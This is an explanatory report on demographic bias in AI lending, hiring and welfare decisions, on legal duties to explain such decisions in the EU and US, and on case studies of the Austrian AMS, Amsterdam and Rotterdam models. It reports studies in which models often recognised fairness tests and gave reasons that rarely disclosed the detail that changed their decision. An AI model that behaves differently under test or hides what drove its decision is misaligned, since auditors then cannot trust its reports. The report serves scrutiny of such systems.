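In one loan application, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but as acceptable in the other because of the applicant's good credit. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs of versions where its decision changed.

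These effects are less certain than they may appear in the table. The rewriting sometimes changed more than the intended detail, so the researchers discarded 42 per cent of the candidate influences. About a third of the unmentioned effects they report have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. Their direction is more consistent, since every unmentioned effect of sex favoured women and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority.

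*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, shows that bias can also affect the official reasons for a refusal. The study gave language models real American mortgage applications and varied the demographic make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. This changed both the decisions and the standard codes for the reasons for denial, without any direct mention of race. A refused applicant could therefore receive different reasons depending on who her neighbours are, but she would see only one set.

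### When reasoning reveals bias or reduces it

Some models openly mention race and sex. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, cited one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. When judging university applications, Grok counted an applicant's background in her favour because it "adds diversity value". An auditor could find that influence by reading the response. In loan decisions, however, Grok described demographic details as irrelevant, and a reader would have to compare decisions to tell whether that was true.

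Asking a model for reasons can reduce a gap in its decisions even if the reasons do not reveal the gap. In Karvonen and Marks's tests with Meta's description, the gap in yes-or-no answers disappeared when the models had to reason first, but it returned when the instructions told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

A larger test found no reliable benefit from asking models for reasons. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names, but languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes. The models chose between pairs of CVs or scored each CV separately, with and without giving two or three sentences of reasons. With reasons, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the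 choices and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the share of jobs for which a group reached the top score. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall pattern was not statistically significant. Chinese and Caucasian men did best and Indian and Malay women often did worst, so the advantage for minorities in the American tests does not hold everywhere.

### Small gaps in newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of CVs with distinctively Black and White names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap (0.14 points).

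Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by changing the names in hiring, lending and medical triage files. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Young and Matthews likewise found no significant difference in 1,386 comparisons of how 17 models assessed patients' pain and treatment, although they could not rule out sizeable differences for some opioid decisions. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports four significant results out of 34, and names suggesting White men scored lowest in all four.

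These results are good evidence that changing only a name now has little average effect in many simple tests. They are consistent with Karvonen and Marks, whose models also showed little bias until the instructions included details about an employer. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal instructions and mostly switched reasoning off, and Gao and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no". Neither study can show whether the models' reasons would have mentioned race.

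Models may also recognise when they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what each was for. The models called a request a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time when it listed identical applications under different names, but only 2 per cent of the time when the applications also differed in quality. Rankings showed no significant difference by race even in these disguised tests, so recognition is unlikely to explain all the small gaps.

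### What a paired test can and cannot find

A paired test can establish a disparity because the two files differ only in the chosen detail. The reasons given for a single decision do not show what the model would have decided about the other version. Reading the reasons for thousands of decisions does not help much either, since every rejected applicant may have a real weakness that the model can cite.

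A small overall gap between groups can hide changes in individual decisions. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave different decisions in 15 per cent of pairs, but the overall gap was only 3 points because the differences went in both directions. The tests used settings intended to give the same answer every time, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the differences but does not rule it out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing a name could alter some applicants' scores even when the average difference between groups disappeared.

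The test also misses any proxy that stays the same in both versions. If a researcher changed only the names, the hypothetical lender that refused everyone from one district would pass, because both versions of each application would get the same decision. Tan and colleagues found that a model could identify applicants' ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages on their CVs. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave every applicant the same language, and models still identified the intended background 76 per cent of the time from community work, activities and interests.

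A model can identify a group without treating it differently. In Chen and Xiao's scoring test, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The form of the question mattered more. When models had to choose between two CVs, the ratio of selection rates fell to 0.39, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, but the apparent disparity disappeared when they could declare a tie.

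Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure effects that changing only the name on a CV would miss. They created 60,884 CVs in which education, experience, names and addresses varied between groups roughly as they do in the American population. They estimated how much of each gap in scores between groups came through qualifications and how much through names and addresses. In 53 of 120 combinations of model, job, CV format and protected attribute, both routes had significant effects. In six others, effects in opposite directions cancelled out, leaving almost no overall gap. They classify education and experience as legitimate and names and addresses as proxies, but acknowledge that this choice depends on the law and the job.

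## What the law requires of explanations and of outcomes

The law partly determines whether a lender may count an applicant's address against her, and it imposes two kinds of duty. A duty to give reasons entitles a refused applicant to learn something about how the lender decided. Discrimination law forbids some differences in treatment and, in many cases, some differences in results, even if the lender explains them well.

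The hypothetical lender that refuses everyone from one district could fulfil its duty to explain and still breach its duty not to discriminate. It can truthfully tell each refused applicant that her address was the reason, while refusing group A four times as often as group B. If these are ethnic groups and the district is a poor guide to repayment, a court could find the lender liable for discrimination. Conversely, a lender that refuses both groups at the same rate still breaks the law if it withholds reasons it has to give.

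### A refused phone contract and the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

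A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an employee rubber-stamp decisions based on a credit agency's score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

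The CJEU explained the right to information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

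An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing more. She went to court again, and the second court appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

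The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and the complexity of the system was no excuse for not giving one. Sending her the formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They also held that the agency had to account for any difference between the favourable score it had sent her and the profile that led to the refusal.

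Because the duty is to explain what was "actually applied", a post-hoc surrogate model that disagrees with the real one about a particular applicant should not satisfy the duty towards her, even if it has 95 per cent fidelity overall. But CK may not be able to check this herself. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. The CJEU held that an Austrian rule generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

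The judgment does not address refusal rates for women and men. Its reasoning starts from the individual's need to understand a decision in order to contest it. The agency could give CK a correct counterfactual and still score women lower than similar men. The GDPR restricts automated decisions based on "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and religion but not sex.

EU lawmakers are considering changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February and will then negotiate with the Council. The digital rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early Council draft dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The current text applies until the institutions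 adopt a new one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and the postponed duties

Many decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person makes them with a computer's help. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers these as well. It applies to decisions based on the output of "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, which includes most credit scoring and hiring systems. A person can ask the deployer, such as the bank using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

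In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the law as it stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Most apply since February 2025, new ones on intimate images and child abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
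| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025, with time until August 2027 for older models |
| Permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias | Applies, and since July 2026 covers more systems and their users |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | Start date of 2 August 2026 left unchanged |
| Checks for bias in training data, human oversight, and telling people that a high-risk system is in use | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III |
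| The same requirements for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 kept its date because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that duties the amendments do not specifically address start when originally planned. EU law therefore gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made using high-risk AI systems more than a year before it requires the developers of those systems to look for bias.

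A bank could still resist a request for an explanation today, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the article that defines them has been postponed until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too but did not. The bank has a better argument if its system is already in use. Under the transitional rules, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An applicant refused by a fully automated decision is therefore safer relying on the GDPR.

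Most of the Act's other transparency duties concern what one organisation must tell another. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. The Act requires the developer to give the hospital enough information to interpret the system's output, but it contains little about what the clinicians who use the system need, and it treats explanations to patients largely as a separate matter. The duty to check for bias, once it applies, will be closer to a rule about outcomes, but the Act does not name a fairness criterion that a system must meet.

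### What an American refusal notice leaves out

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB regulation that implements it, a lender must usually notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse-action notice that either states its reasons or tells her that she may ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. These rules apply even if the lender uses a model that is hard to explain.

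If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant which agency supplied the report and what credit score it used. She can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. Together, the two laws work reasonably well for an applicant whose file shows somebody else's unpaid debt.

They require much less information about the model. The notice need not contain the formula, the weight of each item or the score needed for approval. It also need not identify a change that would have led to approval, although the CJEU thought that such information might satisfy European law. A notice refusing a woman a loan need not include how many other women the lender refused, whether men with similar finances got loans, or whether the lender considered another model.

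Some lenders could not easily supply the group figures, because the same regulation generally forbids them to ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions mainly for mortgages. The ban is meant to stop lenders from using the answers, but it also means that a credit card company has to estimate its applicants' race from names and addresses to check its own approval rates. European law addresses a similar problem by permitting the processing of sensitive data to detect bias.

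### Disparate impact after the federal changes

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which requires no intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. This excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the work.

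Congress wrote the test into employment law in 1991. A claim has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for its business.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative practice that meets its needs with less disparity.

An explanation can help with the first step, because a rejected worker usually has to identify which part of the hiring process caused the gap. Under an exception in the statute, she can challenge the process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A worker facing an opaque hiring model might rely on that exception, but she would still need figures for each group.

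The test has a weaker basis in lending. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. That Act does not mention effects, so the claims have depended heavily on the CFPB's regulation and on how lower courts read the statute.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC told its staff that September to close pending cases that rested only on disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed removing the disparate-impact test from its lending regulation, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids only intentional discrimination. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The EEOC's plan to rescind the four-fifths guidelines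 followed in 2026.

These actions weaken enforcement considerably but do not repeal the employment statute. A rejected worker can still sue the employer, although she loses the help of an agency that could investigate and demand records. State officials can also act under state law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

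### Two models with the same accuracy

The third step of the test has become more important as lenders and employers adopt machine learning, because developers can build many models for the same task. Lawyers look for a model they call a "less discriminatory alternative". Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 200 would pay late, and in group B, 100 would. The lender's current model relies partly on occupation, and a second model uses rent payments instead.

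| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in group A | 300 | 240 |
| – would have paid on time | 160 | 110 |
| Refused in group B | 100 | 160 |
| – would have paid on time | 40 | 90 |
| Late payers who get a loan | 100 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |
| Gap in refusal rates | 20 points | 8 points |

Both models refuse 400 people, half of whom would have paid late, and both lend to 100 late payers. If all the loans are the same size and equally profitable, the lender earns the same with either model. It would therefore struggle to argue that its business needs the first model, which creates a gap more than twice as large as the second.

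To find such a model, a developer trains many versions with different inputs and settings, discards those that predict too poorly, and compares the disparities of the rest. The final comparison should use applicants whose records were not used in the search, because if a developer tries hundreds of models on the same records, one may show a small gap by chance. In the example, the gap in false positive rates also falls, from about 16 points to 4, but a search that narrows one gap can widen another.

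The switch also harms group B, in which the lender now refuses 50 more people who would have paid on time. One of them might complain that the lender chose the model because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used the results. The Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. This suggests that a lender faces less legal risk if it compares models before using any of them, but the ruling was about employment exams and does not settle the question for lending software.

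A refusal letter would not reveal the alternative. An applicant refused under both models might even receive the same reasons each time. The lender holds the records needed to search for an alternative, so a claimant usually has to obtain them through a court and pay an expert to build rival models. A law requiring lenders to search before using a model, and to record what they find, would help the claimant more than a longer list of reasons.

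### From one letter to a presumption of discrimination

Reasons can nevertheless help a claimant start a case. Because the employer or lender usually holds the evidence, EU discrimination law requires the claimant only to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh argue in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (2025) that an explanation can supply such facts.

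Their first example is an invented letter explaining why a technology company did not invite an applicant for an interview. It gives three reasons, in order of importance: less than three years' experience in the sector, attendance at an all-female college, and no experience with the programming language Java. The second reason clearly points to sex, so the applicant could use the letter to argue for a presumption of discrimination. But if the college had ranked fourth, the letter would have omitted it and looked harmless.

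In the second letter, the lender refuses a loan because the applicant opened her oldest current account ten years ago, has four credit cards and has no real-estate loan. Men have historically owned more property than women, so the last reason may be a proxy for sex, but she could recognise this only if she already knew about that difference. EU law also forbids indirect discrimination by sex in services such as lending, where a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Fahimi and colleagues therefore concede too much to the lender when they think that using this input does not break existing rules, since it accurately reflects an unjust society, and that the remedy is political. Whether the lender has an objective justification depends on how well property loans predict repayment and whether a less harmful input would do, and the letter contains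 no information on either.

Older cases show how courts can combine missing explanations with group figures. In *Danfoss* (1989), Danish employees could not tell how their employer calculated individual pay supplements. The CJEU held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women in a fairly large group earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whether the company had hired someone else and on what basis. The CJEU held that she had no right to that information, but that a refusal to provide any could count towards a presumption of discrimination. A company may therefore weaken its position by explaining nothing, though silence does not automatically shift the burden of proof.

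The reasons given to one person seldom show a group pattern, and even a large collection of refusal letters may not be enough. Suppose a consumer organisation collects 200 refusal letters from one lender and finds that 90 of 120 women, but only 20 of 80 men, were refused for part-time work. This is a good reason to investigate, but the letters cover only refusals, so the organisation does not know how many women and men applied or how many part-time workers the lender accepted. The women who sent in their letters may also differ from those who did not. The 200 letters could come from a lender that refuses 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, or from one that refuses both at the same rate for different reasons.

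### What giving reasons is for

Lawmakers often present a right to explanation as a familiar legal safeguard, since courts and public authorities have long had to justify their decisions. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) dispute this comparison. They distinguish four purposes of giving reasons in law and consider whether explanations given to people affected by an automated decision can serve each one.

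- **Better decisions:** An official who expects to defend her decision works more slowly and carefully, and may worry about her reputation or a successful appeal. A model has no such concerns, and a post-hoc explanation comes after it has already made its prediction.
- **Due process:** People need reasons to challenge a decision. But common explanation tools give approximate clues that even experts have to investigate further, and many people struggle to read their charts. The company may also want to defend its decision, and can manipulate the explanation to do so.
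- **Human agency:** Reasons show respect for the person affected and for the decision-maker as someone who acts on reasons. A model is not such a person, and it is unclear whether its output can express respect for anyone.
- **Authority:** Reasons make people more willing to accept a decision. Automated explanations can do this very well, since language models write convincing reasons even for wrong answers.

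Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that these explanations largely fail at the first three purposes and succeed at the fourth, which mainly benefits the decision-maker. They cite a 2017 survey of hundreds of papers, in which research on explaining how systems worked had levelled off or declined while research on increasing trust and persuading users had grown. They therefore ask regulators to reconsider the right to explanation, but acknowledge that they have no replacement for it.

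Their argument about better decisions is persuasive about the model but less so about the people who build and approve it. A bank that must report every principal reason may hesitate to use an input that would embarrass it in a letter. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this possibility and think the effect is probably small, but have no measurements to support that.

The main reply concerns due process. The CJEU reasoned that the right to contest a decision loses much of its value if people cannot understand why the decision went against them. An explanation can serve this purpose without revealing the whole model. An applicant who learns that her debt counted against her can check the figure even if she cannot read a SHAP chart, and a counterfactual is easier still to understand. CK's case also shows that even a bad explanation can be useful. Her favourable score did not fit the refusal,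 which gave the Vienna court grounds to doubt the agency's account. But few people would pursue a case like hers, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month and took more than five years to get from the first Austrian court's decision to the CJEU's ruling.

An explanation helps an applicant appeal only if the reasons it gives are true and the person hearing the appeal has the power to change the decision. Even then, an appeal works best for mistakes about one applicant, such as a missing bank reference. If a woman complains that the lender refuses women too often, she may win a loan for herself while the lender keeps using the same model for everyone else. To challenge the model, she or a regulator needs the right to demand the decisions on other applicants, and a law that treats a disparity in those decisions as a wrong.

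## What disclosure changed in deployed systems

A few public bodies have disclosed enough about automated systems for outsiders to follow what happened next. Austria's employment service published part of a model for sorting job seekers. Amsterdam let outsiders examine a model for checking welfare applications, and auditors and later journalists examined another in Rotterdam. New York City ordered employers to publish statistics about their hiring tools. The questions in each case are who learned what about the system, what gaps between groups were measured, and whether decisions changed afterwards.

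### Austria's three classes of job seeker

In October 2018 the Austrian employment service, the AMS, announced a statistical model called AMAS that would estimate each client's chance of finding work. The model sorted people into three groups (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*). The high group had a chance of more than 66 per cent of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. The low group had a chance below 25 per cent of working at least 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else was in the middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate its spending on this group because it believed that expensive programmes did little for the other two.

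People in the low class could still get support, so Fahimi and colleagues go too far when they write that only the middle class received it. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the low class kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. The AMS also told clients that outside providers would take over intensive support for people with low chances, which would give its own advisers more time for the middle class.

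After critics complained of secrecy, the AMS released a description of the method, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter's *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). It included an example formula that weighted each characteristic. Being female counted for −0.14, and care duties and non-EU citizenship also lowered a person's score. Care duties counted only for women. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that these duties had hardly affected men's job prospects in the data, and the AMS argued that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

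The negative weight could give a woman more support or less, depending on her other characteristics, although many people took it as proof that the system would deprive women of support. The formula adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability, so a weight of −0.14 multiplies her odds of finding work by about 0.87. A man with a 66 per cent chance is on the border of the high class, and his odds are 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. A woman with the same record has odds of 1.69, or a 63 per cent chance, so she is in the middle class and gets more help than a man just above the border. Near the lower border, a similar weight would reduce a 25 per cent chance to about 22 per cent, and she would lose the specialised training. Finding out whether women as a whole would gain or lose requires counting how many fall into each class.

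The AMS did not publish such a count. Austria's ombudsman board, its equal-treatment ombud and the digital rights group Epicenter Works all sent the AMS questions, and its replies filled in some details. But the documentation gave accuracy figures for only some of the model's 96 versions, which covered different groups and lengths of unemployment. These figures were positive predictive values of 80 to 84 per cent for the high class and 81 to 91 per cent for the low class, with none given for the middle class. Allhutter and colleagues point out that such figures do not show how many people the model wrongly left out of a class.

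### Testing the published formula

The published weights allowed outsiders to test a simplified version of the model. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the version for young adults and applied it to records of people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They had data on 678 people and kept 30 per cent of them for the test.

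The model classified 67 per cent of the test group correctly. Only half of the people it put in the high class found work, compared with the 73 per cent given in the AMS's documentation. The reported error rates imply that about a third of the test group found work, so an adviser who put everybody in the middle class would have been right about as often as the model.

Women in the test group were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work, but the model exaggerated the difference and placed women in the high class 19 points more often. Among people who did not find work, women were also 19 points more likely than men to have been placed in the high class. Under the AMS's plan, these misclassified women would have received less help than they needed. The harm to women thus came from scores that were too high, although critics had mostly objected to a weight that lowered women's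 scores.

This result covers about 200 young people in one city and may not hold for older women or those with children. It may also have mattered little in practice for the people studied, because the AMS told the equal-treatment ombud that clients under 25 would keep full support however they were classified.

*Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, reports no systematic evidence that support programmes work less well for people with low chances of finding work than for those with medium chances. If they work at least as well for people with low chances, the AMS's plan to move money to the medium group would not have brought the savings it expected, even with perfect predictions. Publishing the weights could not have revealed this, because they are used to predict who will find work and contain no information on whom a training course would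 help.

### Five years of rulings on the Austrian model

Advisers used AMAS in a voluntary pilot from the end of 2018. They saw a client's class and a computer-generated explanation of it, and could ask a colleague in their office to check a doubtful result. They had to discuss the class with the client and record any disagreement. PPC Land reports that advisers could correct the class and that the software could not then overwrite the correction.

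In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, just as the AMS was about to make it compulsory nationwide. The authority argued that the AMS had no adequate legal basis for profiling clients and that the classification was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority thought the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could check whether advisers followed them. A judgment by Austria's supreme administrative court sets out the authority's reasoning (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

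The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. Three years later the supreme court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS again, because advisers interviewed every client and had real authority to depart from the computed class. The data protection authority had cited experts who warned that people tend to go along with a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that advisers had done so.

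Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as support for continued use of the system and notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. However, VOL.AT reports that the AMS has already deleted the data and that the project is definitively over.

The ban rested on the AMS's legal powers and the role of its advisers, not on a finding that the model treated women or migrants worse. Publishing the weights started a public argument about discrimination, which may have drawn the authority's attention, but an agency whose model had no negative weights could have faced the same ban. It is also unclear how the pilot affected the support people received. Achterhold and colleagues describe their study as the first test of the model on real data, but their data come from before the pilot.

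### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of defrauding the childcare benefits system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam spent several years on Smart Check, a model meant to avoid such mistakes.

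Smart Check predicted which applications for welfare benefits deserved an investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. They find nothing wrong with more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch a larger share of faulty applications.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how much each input adds to a score. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city described the system in a public register and gave journalists its code, documentation and several versions of the model.

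The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member body that represents benefit recipients. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

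### Which mistakes the city tried to equalise

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. This measure was meant to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, calculated this and other measures for the original version.

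| Original model | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were correct (positive predictive value) | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model treated applicants without Dutch citizenship worse on the first three measures, but on the last it flagged Dutch citizens on weaker evidence. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others in these data deserved an investigation. The measures conflict because these rates differ, as in the COMPAS dispute.

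The city's measure can pass a model that wrongly flags blameless people in one group more often than in the other. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have passed the test. But a smaller share of the applicants without Dutch citizenship were blameless, so each blameless person in that group would have faced a higher risk of being flagged. The false positive rates would have been about 35 per cent for that group and 26 per cent for Dutch citizens.

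Because the original model failed even on this measure, the developers reweighted the past cases and retrained it. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had been in order, and did the opposite for applicants with a Western nationality. The gap by nationality almost disappeared in tests on earlier applications, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

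Other gaps grew, including the gap between the two groups' positive predictive values and the gap between the false positive rates of full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. A model that makes fewer mistakes can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. In this case, reweighting the cases did not narrow several gaps at once.

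### How the bias changed direction in the pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the retrained model, which scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register lists it as April to July. During the pilot, the model wrongly flagged different kinds of people than before.

| Who made the selection | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
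|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%), and people with non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Retrained model, earlier applications | Men; almost no gap by nationality |
| Retrained model, pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The pilot also missed its practical aims. Investigations increased, and they uncovered problems about as often as under the old process.

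The model flagged far too many people because more than half of the past cases used to train it had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports finds it harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance may account for some of the change. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women, compared with 80 men. A gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The results also call for caution because the city ran the calculations itself, since privacy law prevented it from releasing individual records, and could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

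In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The explanations played little part in this decision. Anyone could have read the list of 15 inputs before the pilot, and it looked harmless. The retrained model showed almost no gap by nationality on earlier applications but a reversed gap on new ones, even though its inputs and weights were the same. This change was visible only in the results for each group on the new applications.

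Caseworkers then took over again, although the city's own analysis had found that their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. One of the advantages still listed there is that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city wrote this before the pilot, and the entry does not mention that the pilot went badly.

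### Rotterdam's withdrawn model

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Officials used the ranking to help choose whom to investigate.

The city paused the model in 2021 after criticism from outside auditors with government backing. The Pulitzer Center reports that the auditors found people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data might produce biased results. Missing explanations therefore did contribute to the pause in this case, but auditors raised the problem after examining the whole system, rather than a recipient contesting an explanation they had received.

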